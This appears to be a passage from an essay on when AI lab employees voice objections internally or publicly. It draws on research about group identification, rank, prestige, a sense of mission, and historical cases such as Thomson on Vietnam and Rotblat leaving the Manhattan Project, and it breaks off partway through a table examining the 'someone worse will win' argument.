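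Supervisors may trust critics more when they are obviously devoted to the organization, or devoted cadets may phrase their criticism more tactfully or have better ideas. Whatever the reason, a committed employee may have less to fear from objecting internally than a detached one. But the study was about suggestions, not accusations of wrongdoing. An officer who welcomes a new idea for the duty roster may react very differently to a cadet who accuses him of lying.

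### How groups react when outsiders can hear

People usually take criticism of their group better from a member than from an outsider, but a member can lose that advantage by criticizing the group in front of outsiders. In *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey and colleagues, 2005), group members had more negative feelings about criticism made in front of outsiders than about criticism made only among members. They also thought the choice of audience was less appropriate, rated the critic's personality lower, and thought the criticism did the group more damage.

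Elder, Sutton and Douglas (2005), in *Keeping it to Ourselves*, also found that people were more sensitive to a fellow member's criticism, and liked the speaker less, when the audience was outsiders. Another experiment compared critics from inside and outside the group. People were more sensitive to the outsider's criticism in private, as usual, but the difference disappeared when a large public audience could hear.

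Groups are even less forgiving of criticism when they feel under attack. Adelman and Dasgupta (2018), in *Effect of Threat and Social Identity*, found that threat made people suspicious of an insider's motives, so she was no more persuasive than an outsider. Reminding people of the value of dissent and free speech made criticism more persuasive despite the threat. An engineer whose colleagues feel that the press is attacking their lab can therefore expect a worse reception than the same criticism would get at a calmer time.

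These experiments measured how people reacted to hearing criticism, not whether anyone decided to voice it. They can explain an employee's silence only if she expects such reactions, or shares them and would think badly of herself for speaking. A study of political parties by Ashokkumar et al. (2019) comes closer to the critic's own decision. People were reluctant to publicly report a fellow party member's wrongdoing when it was still private, presumably to protect the party's reputation. Those who felt at one with the party were even more reluctant, as were those whom the researchers had put in a position of responsibility for the party.

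That last result complicates the idea that feeling responsible leads people to speak up. A senior researcher who feels answerable for her lab may work hard to stop a bad release and, for the same reason, to keep it out of the newspapers. Some of the people who felt most at one with their party were willing to consider tampering with evidence to protect it.

### One objection, three audiences

Suppose two researchers at the same lab both think an early release will damage the lab. One identifies strongly with it, and the other hardly at all. Each could say, "We promised to finish these tests before release, and we haven't." The theories and experiments together suggest the following predictions, which nobody has tested on lab staff.

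| Audience | Strong identifier | Weak identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Team meeting | Objects, unless the cost seems too high. Colleagues are likely to believe that she means well. | Probably lets it pass. If he objects, colleagues may doubt his motives. |
| The board | Objects if her managers ignored her and she thinks the directors can protect the lab. | Has little reason to bother unless he would gain from a change. |
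| A newspaper | Keeps quiet, because publicity would hurt the lab she is trying to protect. | Feels little disloyalty in speaking, but has little interest in reforming the lab and may just leave. |

The prediction about the board is the least certain. Directors are formally part of the company, but many have jobs elsewhere, and colleagues may see a letter to them as bypassing everyone else who works there. The researcher might also raise the missing tests only after the lab has announced a release date, since Packer suggested that people who identify strongly with a group may put up with a problem until it has grown serious.

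An employee who identifies strongly with the lab could still criticize it publicly. If she has objected at every level and concludes that secrecy is hurting the lab more than a scandal would, going public becomes the loyal thing to do. Some AI lab staff did object internally before they criticized their employer openly. She would also have less reason to keep quiet if a reporter had already exposed the missing tests, because her silence would no longer protect anyone's reputation.

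When an employee who identifies weakly with a lab goes public out of concern for the people its model might harm, identification explains little about the decision. The trade-off between fairness and loyalty is easier for this employee, who feels little loyalty to the lab. A lab's public critics may therefore include some of its most and least devoted staff.

To test whether attachment affects internal and public dissent differently, researchers would need to measure all three in the same people. If the account is right, people who identify more strongly with their organization should object more inside it and less in public. None of the researchers discussed here made that comparison. Packer came close in the Toronto experiments, but averaged all seven ways of dissenting into one score, so we can't compare a speech with a letter to a newspaper.

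The closest available evidence, a Serbian survey by Odri and colleagues, fits half of the prediction. Commitment was associated with more internal reporting, but not with less external reporting. The survey did not measure identification or criticism in the press.

A simpler explanation is also possible: almost all employees who object do so inside, whether or not they are committed. A manager is easier to reach than a journalist and can delay the release, and an employee who talks to the press risks her job however loyal she is. Most federal employees who reported wrongdoing also did so only internally, and loyalty did not predict who went outside. Loyalty probably adds to the reluctance to go public, but nobody has measured by how much.

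## Does high status free people to object or stop them?

A senior researcher who thinks her lab is releasing a model too early can raise it with the chief executive, while a new engineer may struggle to get a meeting. Most people would expect her to use that access. In a survey that Kennedy ran for *Power and Dissent*, 73% of respondents said that moving up a hierarchy makes people more responsible for the organization's ethics, but only 42% thought that power inclines people to live up to that responsibility.

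Graham, who introduced the concept of principled dissent, expected high rank to make people more willing to object, as did most later researchers who studied power. A senior employee has fewer superiors who could punish her and worries less about what they might do. Junior employees often assume that their leaders know best, and someone who performs one routine step of a process may never see what the whole process is for.

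Kennedy and Cameron Anderson predicted the opposite in *Hierarchical Rank and Principled Dissent* (2017). They argued that when a group promotes someone, she identifies with it more and adopts its view of what is acceptable. She may therefore no longer see anything wrong once she is safe enough to object. They tested this with one survey and two experiments.

### Rank and reporting in the federal government

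The survey was a 1992 questionnaire from the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which also ran the 2010 survey that Dungan and colleagues analysed. It covered 11,162 federal employees in five ranks, from trade and craft workers up to executives. Executives' odds of having reported illegal or wasteful activity were about 64% lower than those of the lowest rank. Some of these "reports" were only conversations with family or friends, and when Kennedy and Anderson left them out, the gap fell to 47%. If 10% of the lowest rank had reported something, odds 47% lower would mean that about 5.6% of executives had.

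This comparison includes all employees, which is a weakness because only 17% said they had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. It counts an executive who saw nothing wrong as not dissenting, just like an executive who covered up a fraud. *Power and Dissent* gives separate figures for seeing and reporting, which show how much the effect of rank depends on who is counted.

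| Outcome | Who is included | Change in odds with each step up in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Saw illegal or wasteful activity | All employees | 22% lower |
| Reported it | Only those who had seen it | 16% higher |
| Saw it and reported it | All employees | 12% lower |

If 170 of every 1,000 employees at one rank saw wrongdoing and half of them reported it, there would be 85 reports. These odds imply about 138 witnesses and 74 reports per 1,000 employees one rank higher. The higher-ranked witnesses are slightly more willing to report, but there are fewer of them. The difference in willingness was only just statistically significant.

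Kennedy argues that higher-ranking employees saw less wrongdoing because they identified more with the agency and so judged its practices more kindly. The survey did not measure identification, so she substituted a measure of whether employees felt fairly treated over promotions, awards, training and job assignments. This perceived fairness accounted for part of the link between rank and seeing less wrongdoing. But people who have won promotions have good reason to think promotions are fair, whether or not they identify with the agency.

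Executives may also have seen less waste because less of it was visible to them. Waste often happens far from executives, and subordinates have reason to hide it from people who could fire them. The survey cannot distinguish an executive who never learned of a padded invoice from one who knew about it and thought it was normal.

Executives can also fix a problem without reporting it. A manager who discovers padded invoices and stops them may count as silent if she tells nobody above her. The survey would then understate how often senior witnesses act, but that doesn't explain why fewer senior people said they had witnessed anything.

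Higher-ranking witnesses seemed more likely to report because they felt safer. Higher-ranking employees cared less about confidentiality and protection from reprisals, and once Kennedy accounted for that, rank no longer predicted whether a witness had reported. It is unclear which came first, though, because someone who reported a problem without suffering reprisals might then care less about protection.

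The two opposite effects may also help explain why earlier research on rank, such as Miceli and Near's, was inconclusive. Senior people may speak up more than others in a study that compares only witnesses but less in a study of all employees, and both results could be right.

### Giving strangers a promotion

An experiment can rule out the possibility that senior people see less to object to, because everyone in it faces the same decision. Kennedy and Anderson told 271 participants that they were part of a group and gave them high, low or no particular rank in it. The group had to decide whether to lie to a second group, which did not really exist, to gain $6. Participants made their recommendations after seeing what the other members supposedly wanted.

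When the group wanted to lie, 14% of the high-ranking participants dissented, compared with 39% of the low-ranking ones and 38% of those with no particular rank, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study finds that as leaders gain power, dissent against unethical behavior declines*. High rank cut the odds of dissent by about 75%. Low rank made almost no difference, perhaps because these participants, unlike junior employees, had no job to lose and no boss to face the next morning.

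High rank also reduced dissent when the group wanted to tell the truth, so it made people more conformist rather than more dishonest. If a lab's staff take testing seriously, this tendency should make senior people among the last to suggest skipping a test. But if staff gradually come to treat deadlines as more important than testing, senior people may be slow to notice that anything has gone wrong.

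It is less clear that identification caused the conformity. High-ranking participants identified more with the group, and a statistical test suggested that this explained why they dissented less, but that result is significant only with a control for gender. The third study was a better test because it varied identification directly. Participants faced a similar decision, adapted from a business school case, in conditions that made it easy or hard to identify with the group. Rank mattered only where identification was easy. The analysis covered 152 people across several conditions, so each comparison rests on a small number of people.

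Two other experiments in *Power and Dissent* found no effect of rank on dissent. Neither is among the three studies in the 2017 article. In one, Kennedy prompted people to think about having power without placing them in a real group. They identified more with a group but did not dissent less.

The other experiment comes closest to repeating the main one. About 60 people, some of them newly promoted, judged their group's decision to betray another group's trust in a negotiation. Those with high rank rated the decision as more ethical than the others did (4.74 against 3.72 out of 7), though no more competent. They were just as likely to argue against it. Kennedy suspected that participants were worried about losing their payment, which could have outweighed their moral views. With so few people, the experiment could also have missed a real effect on dissent. Still, the result suggests that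 people's judgment of a practice can shift without changing what they do about it.

All these groups were brief. Those in the main experiment lasted about an hour, and participants could gain at most a few dollars. Being promoted for an hour among strangers probably creates only situated identification. If that is enough to reduce dissent, ten years of promotions at one company might reduce it much more. But over ten years people also learn how the company works and who gets hurt when it cuts corners, which an hour in a laboratory can't reproduce.

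People with real seniority have also made decisions that they may want to defend. A research lead may have approved the testing plan she would now have to criticize, or defended it to a board. Kennedy points out that such people may avoid seeing a problem because admitting it would mean admitting their own mistake. She suggests comparing executives who rose within a company with those hired from outside. Both groups should identify with the employer, but the outsiders have fewer old decisions to defend. If they objected more often, self-justification would be part of the reason senior people stay quiet.

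These studies are reasonable evidence that promotion changes how people judge their own group. The estimate of 75% lower odds of dissent comes from one experiment with low stakes and no real colleagues, so it isn't a reliable estimate for real workplaces. The studies also provide almost no evidence about public dissent, because participants could disagree only with their own group and federal witnesses mostly reported to someone inside the government. The study of political parties by Ashokkumar and colleagues is more relevant here, because people with responsibility for a party were more reluctant to expose a member's wrongdoing in public.

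### How colleagues treat a senior objector

A senior employee who objects can expect a better reception than a junior one. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?*, ran three experiments on how people respond when someone refuses to go along with a questionable practice. People who have already gone along with it tend to dislike the objector for making them look bad. Wellman and colleagues expected them to be more forgiving of a leader, because people think taking a stand is part of a leader's job.

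In the first experiment, workers recalled letting a colleague's bad behaviour pass, and described another colleague who had either objected or stayed quiet. In the second, the objector refused to carry out a hiring task with racist and sexist undertones. In the third, a member of an online team refused to finish a project because of concerns about child labour. Objecting did less damage to how warm a person seemed if that person had formal authority. People were also less inclined to punish high-ranking objectors with insults, pressure or unfriendliness, and in the third experiment they actually punished them less.

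High status may protect women less than it protects men. Wharton's *Deputy Dean Nancy Rothbard Studies Whether Power Protects Women from Workplace Retaliation* describes four studies by Rothbard and a co-author in which high-ranking women faced more retaliation for moral objections than high-ranking men did. Observers saw women who objected as out of control, regardless of the women's rank. An average across men and women could therefore overstate how much seniority protects a woman who leads a research team.

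In one of Rothbard's experiments, participants worked in an online chat with a supposed teammate, who objected that taking ideas from the internet could be plagiarism. In some versions, the teammate added that plagiarism could put the organization and the participants at risk. Participants who saw this warning retaliated less, and a few thanked the teammate for raising the issue.

A researcher at a team meeting could do the same by saying that missing tests would leave the lab exposed if the model failed. She would probably gain less goodwill by saying this in a newspaper interview.

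High rank makes it less risky to object internally, but it may also make people less likely to think an objection is needed. If a lab relies on its senior staff to stop a bad release, they may not see a reason to object.

### Prestige without rank

A 26-year-old engineer at a famous AI lab may have no authority there, but friends ask her what is coming next and recruiters message her every week. An employer's prestige seems to make employees identify with it more strongly. Mael and Ashforth surveyed alumni and found that those who thought their college was more prestigious also identified with it more strongly. The influence could run both ways, since people who love their old college probably overrate its prestige.

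An engineer whose status comes from her lab's reputation can lose status by damaging that reputation, even if the lab never retaliates. Employees of a little-known firm lose little status in a scandal, because the firm gave them little. But reporters pay more attention to an engineer from a leading lab than to an equally well-informed one from an unknown company, and the lab's prestige also helps her find another job. Prestige could therefore make her less willing to criticize the lab but more effective if she does, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

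Sociologists have a different theory of status and conformity, in which people in the middle conform most. Phillips and Zuckerman (2001) explained why this might happen in markets. Customers first decide which firms are serious candidates, then choose among them. A firm at the bottom has no chance of being considered, so it gains nothing by conforming. A firm at the top is sure to be considered even if it is unconventional. A firm in the middle could lose its place among the candidates if it doesn't conform.

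They tested the idea on stock analysts and law firms (Stanford GSB, 2001). Analysts rarely recommend selling a company's shares, partly because the company's managers might stop giving them information. In 1996, fewer than 5% of recommendations were to sell, and the highest- and lowest-ranked analysts were the most likely to make them. The law firm study followed 516 Silicon Valley firms over 50 years. Corporate lawyers look down on family law, and the firms highest and lowest in status were the most willing to take it up.

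The analysts are the more useful comparison for employees, because a sell rating is a public criticism that can lead to the critic losing access. If lab staff behaved like analysts, a star scientist and a disillusioned newcomer would be more outspoken than a team leader hoping for promotion. *Squeezed in the Middle* offers some experimental evidence on individuals. People of middle status were less creative than those above or below them when they knew others would evaluate their work. The proposed explanation is that they feared losing their status.

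*Middle-status conformity revisited* (Prato et al.) argues that this pattern applies only to people with high ascribed status, meaning standing they did not have to earn. Among people without that security, the paper predicts that those at the top and bottom will conform more than those in the middle. It tests this with data on US symphony orchestras from 1918 to 1969.

Kennedy looked for a curve in the federal survey but found that reporting simply fell as rank rose. She suggests that the theory of middle-status conformity works better for firms, which weigh the drawbacks of an unusual move, than for people, who grow attached to groups that honour them. The analysts do not fit that division neatly, because they were ranked as individuals. It may matter more that an analyst does not belong to the company she is criticizing.

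Belonging to one side matters even for top firms. Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman (2013), in *Betrayal as Market Barrier*, noticed that elite corporate law firms often handle divorces but almost never represent individuals who sue over injuries. Of 19 top Boston firms, 14 did some family law, but only two took injury cases for plaintiffs, and both were trial firms that did no corporate deals.

Low prestige can't explain this, because lawyers rank family law even lower than injury law. Phillips and colleagues interviewed 36 people, including lawyers, recruiters and executives who hire law firms. The clients thought divorce work was slightly odd for an elite firm. Injury cases bothered them far more, because companies are usually the defendants. A lawyer at a health-care company said a firm that took injury cases would look disloyal.

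Phillips and colleagues concluded that clients want a law firm to be committed to them as well as capable. High status can settle doubts about a firm's ability, but it doesn't make helping the other side acceptable. An employee's relationship with a lab differs from a law firm's with a client, but the distinction between ability and commitment still helps explain how colleagues treat a celebrated scientist. Her status lets her get away with missing meetings, insulting the company strategy at lunch and refusing to use the approved software. Colleagues might not forgive a single interview with a hostile newspaper, though, because they may see it as siding with the lab's enemies.

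### The effectiveness trap

Some senior people see that their organization is doing wrong but say little, because they want to keep their influence over what it does next. The historian James Thomson described this in a 1968 article about the US government and the Vietnam War. He had watched the decisions from inside. According to the Overseas Press Club of America, which gave the article an award, he was an assistant to three senior State Department officials in turn from 1961 to 1964, then spent two years on the National Security Council staff at the White House.

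*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes an "effectiveness" trap that discouraged officials from objecting to policy. An official's most valuable asset was a reputation for being effective, which came from training, style and connections. Anyone who opposed the prevailing policy too often would start to lose that reputation, so officials let one decision pass to have more say over later ones. They also hesitated to resign in protest, because they might prevent a few bad things by staying but none after leaving.

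Thomson thought this weakness affected some of the most senior officials as well as ambitious young men. These officials had "wealth and fame" and a secure place in history, but they also kept quiet because they did not want to lose their connection with power. If Thomson read them correctly, money and reputation can remove most of the usual reasons for keeping quiet without removing the fear of losing that connection.

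Officials who did speak up faced a subtler problem, which Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, had serious doubts about the war. His colleagues encouraged him to become the official devil's advocate and periodically asked him to make his case. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and let the others feel that they had heard both sides, while the war continued to grow. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

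Thomson admitted that it worked on him too. When his boss at the White House called him his "favorite dove", he felt respected and accepted. The government also assigned doubters to public relations, since they were good at calming other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working time answering critics and meeting delegations. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

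Friendly treatment can therefore make internal dissent ineffective. Critics who are invited to every meeting may feel they have influence when they don't, whereas punishment would at least make their position clear. A senior researcher who has argued for longer testing before five releases, and has seen all five go ahead on schedule, may be in Ball's position.

This is one participant's account, written after he had left the government and while he opposed its policy. Thomson could only guess what other officials were thinking. He conceded that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. We can't know whether Ball's resignation in 1965 would have made any difference.

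Saving influence for later is sometimes the right decision. For example, the researcher might have a 10% chance of delaying this year's release if she opposes it publicly, but she would lose all her influence inside the lab. If she keeps quiet, she expects a 30% chance of stopping an equally dangerous release next year. If these made-up numbers were right, waiting would be the better choice.

But the 30% assumes that she will object next year, when she will have the same influence to protect and another release she could wait for. If there is only a one-in-five chance that she speaks up then, her chance of stopping the second release is 6%, and she would do better to speak now. If she would always find a reason to wait, the chance is zero, and no amount of influence would help the people she means to protect.

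A researcher has the strongest case for waiting to object when she can name the decision she is saving her influence for and say what would make her speak. Her case is also stronger if she has changed leaders' minds before. Having persuaded the lab to postpone a release, for example, is some evidence that her access is worth keeping, while only attending meetings with them is much less. Waiting is also easier to defend when the present harm is small or reversible, because a later success cannot undo an injury that has already happened.

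She should also ask how much influence she would lose by objecting. Thomson's officials held back even in private meetings, where speaking up may be less risky than they feared. Jung and Choi's devoted cadets did not suffer for speaking up, and observers in the experiments by Wellman and colleagues were relatively kind to objectors with authority. Neither study tracked anyone's influence over time, but they give a senior researcher some reason to doubt that one firm objection at a meeting would ruin her. She would probably lose much of her access if she gave an interview to a newspaper, so the case for waiting is stronger there.

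A better argument for restraint than preserving one's influence is that a senior person's public criticism carries a lot of weight, and she may be wrong. Writers on military ethics have considered this problem because officers owe obedience to elected civilians. *Collective Responsibility and the Career Military Officer's Right to Public Dissent* weighs the harm of tolerating an immoral policy against the risk that officers will mistakenly attack a sound one. It favours placing more value on dissent in the United States. *Dissent, Resignation, and the Moral Agency of Senior Military Professionals* (2016) argues that senior officers always keep the moral freedom to dissent, even by resigning.

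Because she might be wrong, the researcher has reason to check her facts, ask colleagues to challenge her and describe the missing tests accurately. Once she has done that, the risk of being wrong is less and less of a reason to wait, but the wish to preserve her influence could keep her waiting for her whole career.

Leaving reduces the pressure but may not end it. A former official may still hope for another appointment, and a former researcher may want her old colleagues to keep taking her calls. Ball left the government in the fall of 1966. Thomson joined Harvard the same year, and his article appeared in April 1968.

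## Does a sense of mission silence staff or give them grounds to object?

People who hold on to influence inside an organization usually want to use it for some purpose, which at an AI lab is often making AI safe. Research suggests that people who care deeply about the purpose of their work will put up with a lot for its sake, but also hold their employer to higher standards than their colleagues do. Which tendency is stronger may depend on whether they still see the purpose as separate from the organization.

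### When the cause and the organization become one

A researcher who wants AI to be safe can see her lab as one way to achieve that, compare it with others, such as a rival lab or a government institute, and may decide that it isn't working. But if she comes to believe that AI will be safe only if her lab stays ahead, she will think that anything that hurts the lab hurts the cause, and giving a critical interview will seem dangerous as well as disloyal. She will also find it harder to judge the lab by its mission, because she now works out what is good for the mission by asking what is good for the lab.

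*Research on Work as a Calling…and How to Make It Matter* (Thompson and Bunderson, 2018) reviews 84 articles about people who see their work as a calling, and reports that they are usually more attached to their organization. Many devoted employees therefore have two reasons to protect their employer, their purpose and their attachment to the organization, though this doesn't show that they confuse the two.

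Walton College's *Raising Awareness* quotes researchers who warn that an organization may profess a cause it doesn't care about in order to make its employees more loyal. An AI researcher's devotion to a cause is therefore poor evidence that her lab shares it. It would be better evidence if the lab had given up money or time for the cause, for example by delaying a profitable release.

### Going along for the sake of science

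In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter instructed them to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but in the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants went all the way to 450 volts. The usual explanation is that people obey authority blindly.

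Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and colleagues disagree. They think participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific purpose, which they call engaged followership. In PsyPost's *Human obedience*, Haslam argues that decent people take part in horrific acts because they come to believe "that what they are doing is right", usually under the influence of people in authority.

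For *Happy to have been of service* (2015), Haslam, Reicher and colleagues studied what participants in Milgram's experiment had written about it, using his archive at Yale. Earlier scholars had argued about how distressed the participants were, but Haslam and colleagues were more struck by how pleased many were to have taken part. According to The Dish's *A Slightly Less Horrible Humanity*, 64% indicated that it had not bothered them at all once it was over. One volunteer was uncomfortable about the shocks but expressed "complete confidence in the instructor" and in the kind of research it was. This volunteer noticed that something seemed wrong but excused it because of the research's purpose.

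The timing weakens this evidence. Participants filled out the survey well after Milgram had told them the experiment's real purpose and written to them about the value of the research. They also knew by then that nobody had been hurt, which makes it easier to be glad of having helped science. Hollander and Turowetz instead studied interviews that captured participants' immediate explanations, and concluded that engaged followership does not fully account for them, according to the magazine The Psychologist. In these interviews, participants said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Relatively few mentioned a commitment to him or to science.

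Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, reply that these interviews are consistent with their theory. This is plausible, because people tend to trust those who seem to share their aims. But the participants may also have assumed that a university would never allow a real injury, whatever they thought of its research. Gibson, in *Developing psychology's archival sensibilities*, warns against treating Milgram's archive as proof of what happened in the experiments.

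The two explanations suggest different reasons why a devoted employee might go along with an early release. She may think the mission justifies the risk, or she may see nothing to excuse because she assumes that people who care so much about safety must have checked that the release is safe. Evidence that nobody had checked would probably change her mind in the second case but perhaps not in the first.

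Milgram's volunteers had no career at Yale to protect. If Haslam and colleagues are right, a sense of purpose can keep people doing a task even without a long attachment to the organization. But the experiments tested whether people would stop doing something, not whether they would criticize it in public.

### What zookeepers put up with, and what they don't

According to Longreads, zookeeping is dirty, repetitive and badly paid, but people volunteer for years and move across the country to do it. Bunderson and Thompson studied it for this reason in *The call of the wild* (2009). They interviewed 23 keepers at one zoo (Knowt, *Study Notes on Neoclassical Calling and Zookeeping*) and then surveyed 982. Many saw the job as a calling, meaning the work their talents had destined them to do.

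Keepers with a stronger sense of calling were more likely to see their work as a moral duty and were more willing to sacrifice pay, comfort and free time for it. They also earned less. In comments to BYU, his university, Thompson suggested that managers may pay such people less because they know these employees won't quit.

The same keepers expected more of their zoo. In their later review, Thompson and Bunderson describe them as "hypercritical" of its actions. Thompson told BYU that employees with a calling can become a "thorn in management's side". When they disagree with a decision, they feel "moral outrage" as well as disappointment.

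The two findings are compatible because they concern harm to different parties. A keeper who accepts low pay bears the loss herself, but if she accepted the zoo's neglect of an elephant, the elephant would suffer. A sense of mission might therefore make people less willing to complain about their own treatment but more willing to object when their employer neglects the cause. A lab researcher might likewise work every weekend without complaint but be furious when the safety team loses its computers.

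Zookeepers who feel called to their occupation could practise it at another zoo. Lab staff who believe that only two or three companies will shape the future of AI see fewer places to pursue their mission, so they may find it harder to separate the mission from their employer.

The survey measured high standards, not whether keepers voiced objections. A keeper can be outraged at management for years without telling anyone at work. Later research has not filled this gap. Thompson and Bunderson sorted the outcomes researchers had examined into ten categories, none of which was dissent.

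Other studies in their review suggest how a calling might keep people from objecting. Music students with a calling judged their own talent less accurately and were less willing to heed discouraging career advice. Devoted lab staff might likewise be strict about each safety test but dismiss the suggestion that the lab should not be building such models at all. Animal-shelter workers whose calling ran into difficulties followed three paths, two of which ended in leaving the organization.

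### A breach of the cause as a broken promise

Moral outrage at an employer makes more sense if the employee thinks it has broken a promise. Management scholars use the term "psychological contract" for what an employee believes she and her employer owe each other, including things nobody wrote down. They used to think of it as an exchange of work for pay, or of loyalty for security and support. *Violations of principle* (Thompson and Bunderson, 2003) added a third kind, the ideological exchange, in which the employee works hard for a cause and expects the organization to show a real commitment to it in return.

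When an organization breaks a promise to serve a cause, it mainly harms people other than the employee. *I Can Only Work So Hard Before I Burn Out* (2018) gives the example of a hospital that cuts funding for patient care. Its staff may see this as a breach even if their own pay stays the same. Employees who believe they were promised a commitment to a cause therefore watch much more of what their employer does. They also have a strong basis for objecting, because they can ask the organization to keep its word instead of asking it to adopt their personal morals.

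How an employee reacts may depend on why she thinks the breach happened. The 2003 theory offers four explanations, which could apply to a lab's early release like this:

| Explanation | What the researcher might think |
|---|---|
| The organization deliberately broke its promise | "They never meant to finish the tests." |
| The two sides understood the promise differently | "They think the tests they ran were enough." |
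| Survival or money has displaced the cause | "Investors now decide when we release." |
| A partner with other values has too much influence | "Our biggest customer wanted it by June." |

A meeting might resolve what an employee sees as a misunderstanding. But if she thinks money has replaced the mission, she has less reason to expect her managers to listen, and more reason to leave or to tell outsiders.

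Some promises leave room for interpretation, but an employer's past good conduct makes no difference when it breaks one that Thompson and Bunderson call a "moral hot button". An example would be a human rights organization moving work to places with abusive labour conditions. When the lapse is less serious, a long record of serving the cause leads some employees to overlook it and others to look for more lapses. *A multi method study of the ideologically infused psychological contract* (Cnop-Nielsen, 2020) found that staff in a children's cancer department got over minor breaches for the sake of the mission.

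Employees who think their employer has neglected its ideals can also respond by working harder. *Serving the cause when my organization does not* (Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 362 doctors and nurses at a Chinese public hospital and asked their supervisors how much extra work each one did for patients. Staff who thought the hospital had neglected its medical ideals brooded about it more. Those who brooded more also thought more about their own values, and those who did so did slightly more for patients, such as staying late to treat them.

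This chain of effects was tiny. Even among staff who identified strongly with their profession, each extra point of perceived breach increased extra service through this chain by about 0.005 points on a five-point scale. The direct correlation between breach and extra service was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Still, staff may compensate for a breach instead of protesting about it. If a researcher spends her weekend running tests that her lab skipped, she serves the mission but also makes it easier for the lab to skip them again.

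Disappointed employees seem to defend their employer less. *Impact, Interrupted* (Nielsen, Sharma and Goering, 2025) surveyed 1,491 university alumni with full-time jobs. Those who thought their organization was limiting the good they could do were less likely to think it had kept its promises to its cause. For 228 participants, a co-worker rated how often they praised the organization and defended it against criticism. People who thought it had broken its promises praised and defended it less (the correlation between kept promises and praise was 0.30). They also admitted to slacking off more.

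Only 2% of the alumni that Nielsen and colleagues invited took part, and most presumably worked in ordinary jobs. But this is among the few studies to measure how employees talk about their employer to outsiders. It suggests that employees become less inclined to defend their organization's reputation when it breaks its commitment to a cause. Declining to defend a lab at a dinner party is much milder than criticizing it in a newspaper, and nobody has shown how often one leads to the other.

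### Leaving the Manhattan Project

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs had a clear mission to get the bomb before Nazi Germany did. One of them, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, according to Digital Commonwealth.

In a 1985 essay, published in part by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explained why he left. In March 1944, he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's director, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. That purpose went against the cause he had joined to serve, but he stayed nine more months. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about him, he said he was very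 unhappy about the work but couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut to the bomb.

Late in 1944, a US intelligence team reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Groves presumably passed the news to James Chadwick, Rotblat's mentor, who told Rotblat. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The article's author knew of no other scientist who quit for this reason.

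Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, both before he left and long afterwards. The most common reason was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and to debate the bomb's use only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to campaign against its further use in peacetime. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

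These are one man's recollections of other people's motives, written 40 years later. But if they are accurate, the original mission did little to keep people there once Germany was out of the race to build a bomb. Some found a new mission in the war against Japan, and others stayed for reasons unrelated to any mission. Rotblat had joined for a single purpose that he could define separately from the project, so he could tell when it no longer applied.

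He did not dissent in public or tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Security officials threatened to arrest him if he did, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure therefore gave the others no reason to question their own decision to stay. The threat also makes the case a poor guide to public criticism of AI labs, whose staff do not face wartime secrecy laws.

Other scientists stayed and objected through official channels. In a petition to President Truman dated July 17, 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues wrote that Germany's defeat had ended the danger of a German atomic attack. They asked Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. They used the project's original purpose to challenge the planned bombing. Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

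Scientists who wanted to prevent another war disagreed about whether to use the bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, declined to support Szilard's appeal and wrote to him that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal. A group of the project's scientists argued against a surprise attack on Japan in the Franck Report, which the government classified. According to CERN Courier, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, scientific leaders with access to high officials, advised immediate military use instead.

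### "If we fall behind, someone worse will win"

Rotblat kept working because a worse rival might still have been ahead. Staff at an AI lab can give the same reason for not criticizing it in public, and Jacob Coxon has described reasoning of this kind at Anthropic. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. My lab is more careful than the rivals that would gain if it lost ground.
2. The world is safer when a more careful lab is ahead.
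3. Public criticism from me would set my lab back.
4. Less careful rivals would gain from its loss.
5. The resulting harm would be greater than any good my criticism did.
6. I should do whatever causes the least harm.

It follows that I should not criticize my lab in public. This conclusion depends on all six premises. For example, if the lost customers would go to equally careful labs, my criticism would not help a less careful lab.

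The argument is stronger than it may sound, because it requires only that the lab be better than whoever would replace it, not that it be good. Criticism may also do the most damage to the more careful labs. A lab that publishes its safety promises and test results gives critics more to examine than a lab that publishes neither. Staff who care about safety may be concentrated at the careful labs too, so those labs would suffer most if employees regularly spoke out. An employee can accept this argument without any selfish motive. Even someone who has pledged to give her equity away could believe that the lab's success matters more than one release.

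The sixth premise is a moral one, and people who think they have a duty to warn the public regardless of the consequences will reject it. The other five are mostly factual claims, so evidence could disprove them.

| Premise | What would count against it | Why it is hard to check from inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1. My lab is more careful | Outside testers find that rivals test as thoroughly and keep as many promises | She knows her colleagues' good intentions but sees only what rivals publish |
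| 2. A careful leader makes the world safer | The leader drops its precautions to stay ahead, or its lead makes rivals rush | She hears the case for staying ahead mostly from people whose job is to stay ahead |
| 3. Criticism would set it back | Labs keep their customers, recruits and investors after staff criticize them | Her colleagues' anger can feel like damage to the lab |
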